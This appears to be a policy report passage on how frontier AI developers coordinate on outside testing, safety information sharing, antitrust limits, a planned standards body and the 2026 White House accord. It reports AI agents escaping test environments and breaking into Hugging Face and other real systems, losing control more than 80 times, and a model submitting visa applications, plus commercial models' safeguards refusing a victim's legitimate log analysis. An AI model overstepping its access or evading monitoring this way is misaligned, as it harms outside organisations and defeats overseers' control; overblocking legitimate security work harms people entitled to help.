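The institute has also changed. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name, and reported that its staff had begun giving informal reports to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Developers had made their agreements with a technical body inside the Commerce Department. If the White House now hears about the results informally, more people may be learning about a model's weaknesses than its developer expected when it signed. A developer worried about this could ask for a list of the offices that may see its results.

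### One evaluator with many agreements

An independent evaluator can get AI developers to accept common terms without bringing them together. METR has come closest to doing this. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence to let METR publish. The four developers accepted a similar procedure, although each dealt with METR separately.

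METR can ask for consistent terms partly because it depends less on any one developer's money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. In February 2026, it also published a note on how it protects confidential information. A developer can therefore check the security terms before negotiating and see that METR has publicly made the same promises to rival developers.

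Suppose an evaluator asks six developers, one after another, for the right to publish its conclusions without their approval. The first would agree on its own, the second if one other already has, the third if two have, and so on up to the sixth, which would agree only after the other five. The evaluator can sign all six by approaching them in that order. But if even the most willing developer wants one other to go first, nobody signs, although all six would have signed together. In that case, they need an all-party session or a set of conditional commitments to reach agreement.

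The same process can spread weak terms. If one developer wins the right to approve an evaluator's report, the next will ask for it too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. In September 2026, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work, including independent control of findings. More than 200 researchers signed it. If evaluators keep to a common minimum, developers will find it harder to choose whichever evaluator asks for the least.

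### Matching an offer in public

Anthropic and OpenAI also coordinated on access without negotiating in either format. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made the same pledge within days and said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Embedded evaluators would follow how a company builds its models, whereas most outside testers see only a finished version. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings they cover, so watching training and talking to staff could reveal problems that tests miss.

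Anthropic did not make its offer conditional on OpenAI's response, so OpenAI could have stayed silent and let Anthropic bear the burden alone. OpenAI may have matched the offer because refusing would have looked bad after a summer of incidents involving its agents, or because it already favoured the idea. Each promise became common knowledge as quickly as it would have in a formal session. But the companies had committed only to the same principle, and each still had to negotiate the details with evaluators.

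Those negotiations were private and soon turned to the terms that the public promises had seemed to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

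Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It does redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. Redactions can matter because the details a company regards as secret may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

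One proposal in the talks would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations as well as individuals, it could prevent an evaluator such as METR from comparing several developers. It would also slow the spread of common terms, since each evaluator would know fewer companies' practices. A narrower rule could require a separate team at each company but let the organisation use the same methods at all of them.

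The pledges have produced some results. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The evaluators argued against such arrangements in their letter, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. In October, Faculty's access and reporting terms were still unsettled.

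OpenAI had not announced an evaluator by then. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was "actively finalizing contracts", and no later announcement of a signed contract is known. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two men also said staff were now afraid to deal with third parties, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, an agreement that lets evaluators question staff should also specify what staff may tell them.

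Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's testing still took place inside the companies in mid-November. The White House accord also called for an external auditor or evaluator but did not specify how the reviews should work.

### Fifteen pairs and thirty arrangements

Suppose six developers each want to test all the others' models, following the example of OpenAI and Anthropic. Among *n* developers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six developers form 15 pairs. Each pair needs two access arrangements, one in each direction, for a total of 30. The sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments would form 120 pairs and need 240 arrangements.

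If six developers negotiate all eight terms separately for each arrangement, they have 240 decisions to make. They could instead agree on some terms in a common template and leave the rest to a bilateral annex for each arrangement. Security, ownership of findings, right of reply and publication are the best candidates for the template, because the developers have similar worries about them. The model version, safeguards, depth and time would go in the annexes. The developers would then make 4 decisions together and 120 in pairs, or 124 in all. A seventh developer would add 12 arrangements, which would need 48 new decisions instead of 96.

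The template would apply to every developer, so they should negotiate it in an all-party session, perhaps from a draft that a facilitator holds. The annexes reveal which unreleased models a company has and how it protects them, so each pair should negotiate its own annex through a confidential channel. Frontier developers are not known to have agreed on such a template. Any template would have to comply with competition law on exchanging sensitive data.

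The least willing developer could weaken the template, so the template should set only a minimum. A pair could then agree in its annex to earlier access or fuller publication, but not to less. The parties would also need to review the minimum regularly, because one that nobody revises can become the usual standard.

The developers may not need all 30 arrangements. If they only want at least one rival to test each company's models, they could form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C, and so on until F tests A. That takes 6 arrangements, or 12 if every developer has two testers. But in a ring, A gives access to F and receives it from B, so no two developers exchange access with each other, and A can't easily punish B for providing too little. All six would also have to agree on the ring together, and if one withdrew, another would have no tester and a third would have no models to test.

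An outside evaluator reduces the number of agreements further, since it needs only six to test six developers. Developers can also share their tests. Bowman and colleagues thought that openly releasing evaluation materials could reach more developers than direct coordination, and OpenAI called in its report for more standard testing software to make future exchanges easier. A developer that runs a rival's published test on its own model doesn't have to give anyone access, but outsiders have to trust it to run the test properly and report a bad result.

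## Sharing information under competition law

Developers that test their models or investigate attacks learn things that could also make rivals' models safer. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, but it restricts sharing a jailbreak much less than sharing a launch date. The best-documented arrangement for sharing safety information among frontier developers is the agreement that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025.

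### What the Forum's members share

The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what the companies could exchange, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum also tried some smaller exchanges, helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

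The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak or corrupted training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses for this information, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. For example, a company could use a rival's report of a jailbreak to fix its own filters, but not to win over the rival's customers.

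Developers can respect these limits more easily when they share information about flaws than about capabilities. If A warns B that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, B also learns how advanced A's research is, and B's managers can hardly ignore that when they decide what to build next.

The Forum's public documents describe a secure, confidential system that connects the teams working on each risk, but they do not set out each step a report takes. The description suggests a likely route, in which A's security team finds a jailbreak, a lawyer checks that it fits one of the categories, and A removes any commercial details before sending the report to the teams that need it.

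A common agreement does not require every member to receive every message. If A finds a jailbreak that works only on B's model, A has a good reason to tell only B until B has fixed it. Because both have already signed the agreement, they don't need to negotiate confidentiality and permitted uses first, and the other four members know what kind of information A and B may share.

It isn't clear whether the Forum's agreement lets a member leave others out. If it does, it should require the member to warn every company whose model has the flaw. Otherwise A could warn a business partner and leave another rival exposed. Some members have such ties. According to AI Central's critical commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

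In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have legitimate or harmful uses. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies but has given no figures that outsiders could check.

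The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared methods for detecting Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models. If so, three of the Forum's six members used it for a problem that affects their profits as well as safety. A competition authority would look more closely at that than at members sharing information about a jailbreak.

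### Who told whom about the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how safety information travelled in an emergency. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which takes its timeline from a talk by OpenAI.

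| Date in July | Who told whom | Content | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–6 | OpenAI told a software supplier, JFrog | Agents had exploited a flaw in its product | Report to supplier |
| 16 | Hugging Face told the public | An AI agent had broken in, but the model was unknown | Blog post |
| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face | Had the intrusion affected OpenAI's data? | Contact as a customer |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other | Stolen credentials and other traces matched | Direct contact |
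| 21 | OpenAI told the public | Its models were responsible | Blog post |
| 27 | Anthropic told its testing partner and two affected organisations | Its own models had broken into real systems during tests | Direct contact |
| 30 | Anthropic told the public | It had found three such incidents | Blog post |

Willison's timeline dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July instead of 17 July. Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement by the time it published its post. No public account says any of these warnings went through the Frontier Model Forum. Hugging Face is not a member, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, says the Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

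OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its models were behind the attack and contacted Hugging Face the same day. Most of the ten-day delay reported in a Tom's Hardware headline therefore came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

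A rule requiring developers to warn each other within a day of tracing an incident would have changed little, because OpenAI went public a day after it found the link. A rule on near misses would have helped more, because by 5 July OpenAI's staff were investigating unusual activity on the software that the agents had taken over. According to Willison, OpenAI then revoked the stolen credentials and deleted messages the agents had left for each other.

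If OpenAI had told the Forum's members about this on 6 July, Anthropic could have started reviewing its own tests 17 days sooner. It started on 23 July, after OpenAI's public statement, and found all three of its incidents by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. But OpenAI may not have understood on 6 July how serious the problem was, and a warning to the Forum's members would probably not have protected Hugging Face.

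OpenAI and Hugging Face might also have found the connection sooner if they had compared technical evidence when they first spoke. On 20 July Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If it had already found that name by 17 July, a routine exchange of evidence would have identified OpenAI three days earlier.

Hugging Face needed information from developers during its investigation too. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An emergency contact at each developer could have confirmed that Hugging Face was the victim and given it access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the two companies had connected the incidents.

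Fear of liability may discourage developers from reporting near misses, since their opponents in court can demand the reports. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to NPR, the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It isn't known whether OpenAI had told the Forum's other members about these cases.

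Competition law would have been a poor reason for OpenAI to stay silent. OpenAI could have warned its rivals that agents had escaped from a test, and it would not have needed to share any information about prices, customers or launch plans.

### What US law lets rivals discuss

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A spoken understanding can count as an agreement, and courts may infer one from how companies behave. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute serious cases as crimes.

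Sharing information can be illegal even when nobody promises anything. Suppose A can spend 6 to launch its next model a month early. A thinks that if it doesn't, there is an even chance that B will launch first and cost it 20 in lost sales. That is an expected loss of 10, so A spends the 6. But if B privately tells A that B's model won't be ready for months, A saves the money and customers wait an extra month. B has promised nothing, but competition between the two has weakened. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, and worry most about secret information on what a particular company will charge, produce or release.

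Developers may be unable to defend the extra month on safety grounds, even though some advocates of AI safety would welcome it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price and claimed that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers could still argue that a safety standard improves their products or gives customers more confidence to buy them, since those are benefits to competition.

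Sharing a description of a jailbreak or a method for testing models carries little risk under competition law. The risk grows if the description reveals when a company will launch or how much computing power it has bought. Under a standard that specifies which tests to pass, developers can still compete on how quickly they pass them, but an agreement not to launch before March, or not to train a larger model this year, removes that competition. A minimum testing period of 30 days falls between the two. It is easier to defend if the tests take 30 days than if the companies chose the number to slow each other down.

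The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. In a precedent from 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The carmakers had slowed work that would have benefited the public, while AI developers would say they were slowing work that endangers it. But the government's theory of harm, that rivals had agreed to innovate more slowly, could apply to both.

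Companies can also break the law by using standards to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though governments often adopted the association's code as law. Large AI developers that wrote a test only their own models could pass would face a similar complaint.

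### Legal protection and its limits

Existing US law offers several forms of protection, although none gives developers general permission to limit the pace of their work together:

| Protection | What it gives developers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research ventures, under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts use the rule of reason, and plaintiffs get only their actual losses if the venture notifies the authorities within 90 days | Excludes exchanges of price or sales data that the research does not require |
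| Standards bodies, under a 2004 amendment to the same Act | Similar protection for the body itself | Does not extend to the companies that take part |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempts exchanges of certain information about cyber threats and defences | Does not cover everything the Forum's members share, and has needed renewal |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan | Does not bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind |
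| Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act | A defence against competition claims for agreements made under government supervision | The president must first find a possible threat to national defence |

Most of this protection is unavailable to developers who keep their channel's existence secret, because the authorities publish a notice naming the members of a research venture and the Justice Department normally publishes its review letters. Two developers can keep the jailbreaks they exchange confidential, but may have to reveal that they exchange them. A review letter can take months, so developers should seek one for a permanent procedure rather than wait for an emergency.

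US guidance on other kinds of cooperation is out of date. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20 per cent of the market. According to AI Central, the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One research group proposed a threshold of 25 per cent for research collaborations. Such a limit might not help the largest developers, whose combined share may be much larger. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views, still raised the question of whether safety cooperation needs clearer guidance.

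Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a standard normally raises no concern if every interested company can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The guidelines are stricter about sharing secret information. A single conversation about future plans may break the law. A company that only listens may also be liable, because the Commission presumes the company will use what it hears unless it clearly objects.

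In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros because they had used technical talks with Daimler to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank that holds AdBlue, a liquid used to clean diesel exhaust. Developers who agree on a safety test should therefore state that any of them may do more than it requires.

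### The dispute over a waiver

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed, since companies can probably write a testing standard under existing law, as Lehane suggested, but a joint limit on pace is the kind of agreement that courts are most likely to condemn. Miller, a competition lawyer, also argued that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

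The US authorities seem unwilling to grant the request. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already expressed deep suspicion of such proposals. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar view. "Moat-digging" is slang for making it harder for new competitors to enter a market. Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei had called for a narrow one, so part of the dispute may be about how much the companies have asked for.

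Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In the opinion piece *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further and called the request a ruse. The smaller companies have reason to fear the costs. If a jointly written standard requires a 20 million dollar audit, a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars spends 0.1 per cent of it on the audit, while one with revenue of 100 million spends 20 per cent. A limit on pace could instead help smaller companies catch up if it applied only to the most advanced models. So the terms of a waiver, and who may negotiate under it, matter more to these companies than whether one exists.

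Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than simply reaching similar opinions in public. But the case shows that developers can be sued even if officials decide not to act, and only Congress could reliably protect them from private lawsuits.

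Developers who want a limit on pace could also propose a mandatory one together without a waiver, because US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would hurt their competitors. But they could not safely agree among themselves to obey the limit while Congress was still deciding.

### Safeguards for each format

The safest arrangement for an all-party session is a written agenda that lawyers have approved, a lawyer in the room who can stop a conversation, and minutes that everyone receives. Developers should also agree beforehand that if someone mentions a launch date, the others will object at once, record the objection, and leave if the discussion continues. A lawyer's presence does not by itself make a conversation between rivals confidential in court, so participants should expect that a judge may read the minutes.

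The same precautions work for a bilateral channel, but secrecy makes companies less likely to use them. Suppose a court knows only that A and B both delayed their models, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that they had agreed to do so. It then learns that they met privately beforehand, which it considers four times as likely if they had an agreement as if they did not. The probability rises to 57 per cent, which is enough to show an agreement in a civil case, where the plaintiff has to prove only that one is more likely than not. If the companies then produce reliable minutes showing that they discussed only jailbreaks, and the court considers such minutes half as likely if they had an agreement, the probability falls to 40 per cent.

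Minutes protect only companies that have kept to lawful subjects. A recorded session in which six developers agree to postpone their launches would put them at greater legal risk than an unrecorded talk between two about a software flaw. The session would involve more of the market and give a plaintiff written evidence.

An illegal exchange of information remains illegal when it goes through a facilitator. In 2015 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price agreement among five book publishers through its separate dealings with each. A facilitator who passes launch dates between developers in private caucuses could create the same kind of problem. Even asking each company what testing period it would accept could be risky if the answer reveals its launch plans. The facilitator should have its own competition lawyer and refuse to pass on commercial information that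 is not needed for the safety work.

A neutral body can also collect sensitive figures and publish only totals or averages. If only companies A and B report how many times they lost control of an agent, A can work out B's number from the average. For example, if A had 4 cases and the average is 7, B had 10. If six companies report, A can work out only the total for the other five. In guidance on health care, US authorities accepted surveys in which an outside body combined data at least three months old from five or more providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it remains a sensible model.

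Averages are useful for tracking how often tests go wrong, but fixing a jailbreak requires detailed warnings, which need a separate channel with strict limits on their use. The Frontier Model Forum could manage both kinds of sharing, but it would have to keep individual companies' figures from its own board, because all six board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are executives of the member companies. It should also let non-members receive warnings about flaws in their models. Its plan to try sharing with other frontier developers would be a start, and would weaken the complaint that the largest companies keep safety information for themselves.

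## The standards body and the White House accord of 2026

In September 2026 American developers negotiated over common safety rules in two ways at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were holding private small-group talks about a permanent standards body. Meanwhile, an idea that reportedly began with Mark Zuckerberg within days became the White House accord, a one-page pledge that six companies signed. Both efforts dealt with the same administration and followed the same summer of incidents, so they are easier to compare than most of the diplomatic cases. But designing an institution is a different task from writing a one-page pledge, which limits what the comparison can show about the format of negotiations.

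### The stalled executive order

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the three companies had first hoped for federal oversight, but that the plan stalled because too few Trump administration officials backed a draft executive order. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributed the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since the executives' objections could have reduced officials' support for the draft. Neither has been independently confirmed, because both articles rely on the same report in The Information, which used unnamed sources.

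According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in any further. This left each side waiting for the other, because the companies had wanted the government involved, and Amodei thought rivals needed an antitrust waiver for part of what they wanted to discuss.

The request also went to three companies that already favoured a common body. A willing group can finish a draft sooner, but Meta and Nvidia could repeat their objections if the White House tried to turn that draft into policy.

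### What the standards body would do

The planners tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA gets much of its power from the law. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel its members. A body that three AI developers set up without the government would start with none of this. A company that disliked its standards could refuse to join, and a member could leave. Stan noted that nobody had yet set out what enforcement powers it would have.

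Under the plan 李 described, the body would support outside testing of models before their release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have made. That could fix a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

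The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need. They wanted to add more tests to CAISI's. A second tester could catch flaws that CAISI missed, but a developer could then publicise only the more favourable result unless the rules required it to disclose both.

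The group had also begun to discuss who would run the body. Candidates for its senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Nobody had formally approached some of them, and some may no longer have been under consideration. The list suggests that the group wanted leaders whom both Republicans and Democrats would accept. Finding a scientific adviser without ties to the companies or their testers would be harder. METR, for example, already evaluates the founders' models and might want a certificate from the new body.

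### Who would have to follow the standards

It was also unclear which companies the standards would cover. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, according to 李. Those companies could be covered later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that the body itself would choose.

Suppose the founders' best models score 110, 108 and 105 on the chosen benchmark, Meta's best model scores 98, and the threshold is 100. Meta avoids the cost of compliance for now, as a holdout would. If its next model scores 102, it has to follow rules its competitors wrote while it was outside. The founders could also bring Meta in at once by lowering the threshold to 95. Meta therefore has a reason to care about a body it isn't expected to join at first, as does any company approaching the frontier.

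Open-source developers also worry that a standard might require companies to monitor how people use their models. Google can do this because its model runs on its own computers, but a developer that lets anyone download its model can't, however careful it was before release. According to 李, some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to take part in writing its standards.

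The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the founders hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December 2026 there was no known announcement of a launch, and no public charter or list of members. The talks may still have been on schedule. Members of the Frontier Model Forum needed about a year to decide what safety information they could exchange, a smaller task than setting up an organisation to write standards and certify auditors.

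### A pledge in less than ten days

The accord took much less time. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who started thinking about it during a state dinner the week before the signing. This account relies on an unnamed source. If it is right, the companies went from first idea to signed text in less than ten days.

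The Information published its article on the standards body the same week as the dinner. Three competitors were planning standards that might one day apply to Meta, so Zuckerberg had a plausible reason to want a text he could shape himself. No known evidence shows that this was his motive. He may equally have wanted to give the president an alternative to the executive order he had opposed, or have thought that the industry needed a common starting point.

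Trump presented the accord on 29 September. The signers were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Neither did executives from the chipmaker AMD or the software company Palantir. It isn't clear whether anyone asked them to sign. The accord is for companies that develop and deploy frontier models. That might explain why AMD didn't sign, but Nvidia, also mainly a chipmaker, did, and Microsoft and Amazon train their own models.

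Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. The first is a set of technical and operational controls inside the company. These should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release, and should stop it from hacking or unexpectedly entering other systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor and oversees the repairs.

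Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. But financial auditors can compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, and the accord has no equivalent for AI models. It does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could each receive a clean report after tests of very different difficulty.

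None of the four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a model, so in this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which governments could later turn into laws or regulations, so the companies could sign first and argue about the details later. The meetings also gave a place to Meta and xAI, which had none in the private talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

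### From one page to a schedule

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to follow up on the accord, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The companies would now discuss common standards with the FTC chairman, a competition official who had already expressed suspicion of their request for a waiver. He could warn them early if a proposal seemed unlawful, but his presence would not protect them from private lawsuits.

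An incident prompted the task force's first action. One of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

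On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force met representatives of all six signatories. The meeting was an all-party session for the accord, though not for the industry. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted the news site Semafor's report that the participants had set deadlines for four central goals. The table below combines CNA's summary of the White House statement with the gaps noted by Business Standard and by Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

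| Layer | Promise in September | Added on 3 December | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and prevent unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover, and when they must be fully working |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December | No further detail published |
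| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December | The testing method, and when the first audit must be finished |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and repairs | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance | Whether missing the date would count as a breach |

The December session made the accord more specific about when the companies should act, but did much less to clarify what they should achieve. On 1 January an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor, a question with a clear answer, but still can't tell from the published commitments whether that auditor has to see unreleased models or may publish its findings. A company could also meet a deadline with something it was already doing. Anthropic, for instance, had named an outside evaluator weeks earlier under its own pledge.

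The deadlines may also come in the wrong order. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the planned standards body, which would certify auditors, may not exist until 2027. If a company signs a multi-year contract with a weak auditor, certification would be of little use until the contract ends. The companies could avoid this by hiring their first auditors for one year, or by requiring them to seek certification once it is available.

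It is also unclear how much of the schedule was settled in the session itself. Officials may have agreed on the dates with each company beforehand and used the meeting to confirm them. Faisal wrote that the task force and the companies would now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum "rather than through separate channels for each firm", which would mean that such channels had existed. CNA's summary does not mention this change, and no known first-hand source confirms it. The Forum would also be an odd choice, because Nvidia and Musk's company are not members, while Microsoft and Amazon are members but did not sign the accord.

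Even if officials had prepared the dates in private, the session let each of the six companies hear the others accept the same dates. A company willing to pay for an audit only if its rivals did too would have had more reason to go ahead. Publishing the dates adds some pressure, since a company without an auditor on 1 January will stand out if the other five have one.

### The Paris declaration

President Macron's declaration of 9 November brought governments and companies together in one large meeting. About 50 people joined by video, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). They included the leaders of eight countries besides France, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, officials from the United Nations and the OECD, and executives such as Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The Élysée published the declaration, *Paris Call for AI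 safety and security* (2026), the same evening. French officials had probably agreed most of the wording with the signatories beforehand, since 50 people are unlikely to have drafted it during a video call.

The declaration covers some matters that the White House accord leaves open. According to Arab48, the signatories want common technical standards for assessing risk, so that outsiders can compare the safety of different models. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a uniform format and to warn one another about serious incidents, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Libnanews reported that the results would go into a public directory. An outsider could use such a directory to see that two companies had passed tests of different difficulty, which the accord's audits might not reveal. But the French communiqué set no timetable for any of this.

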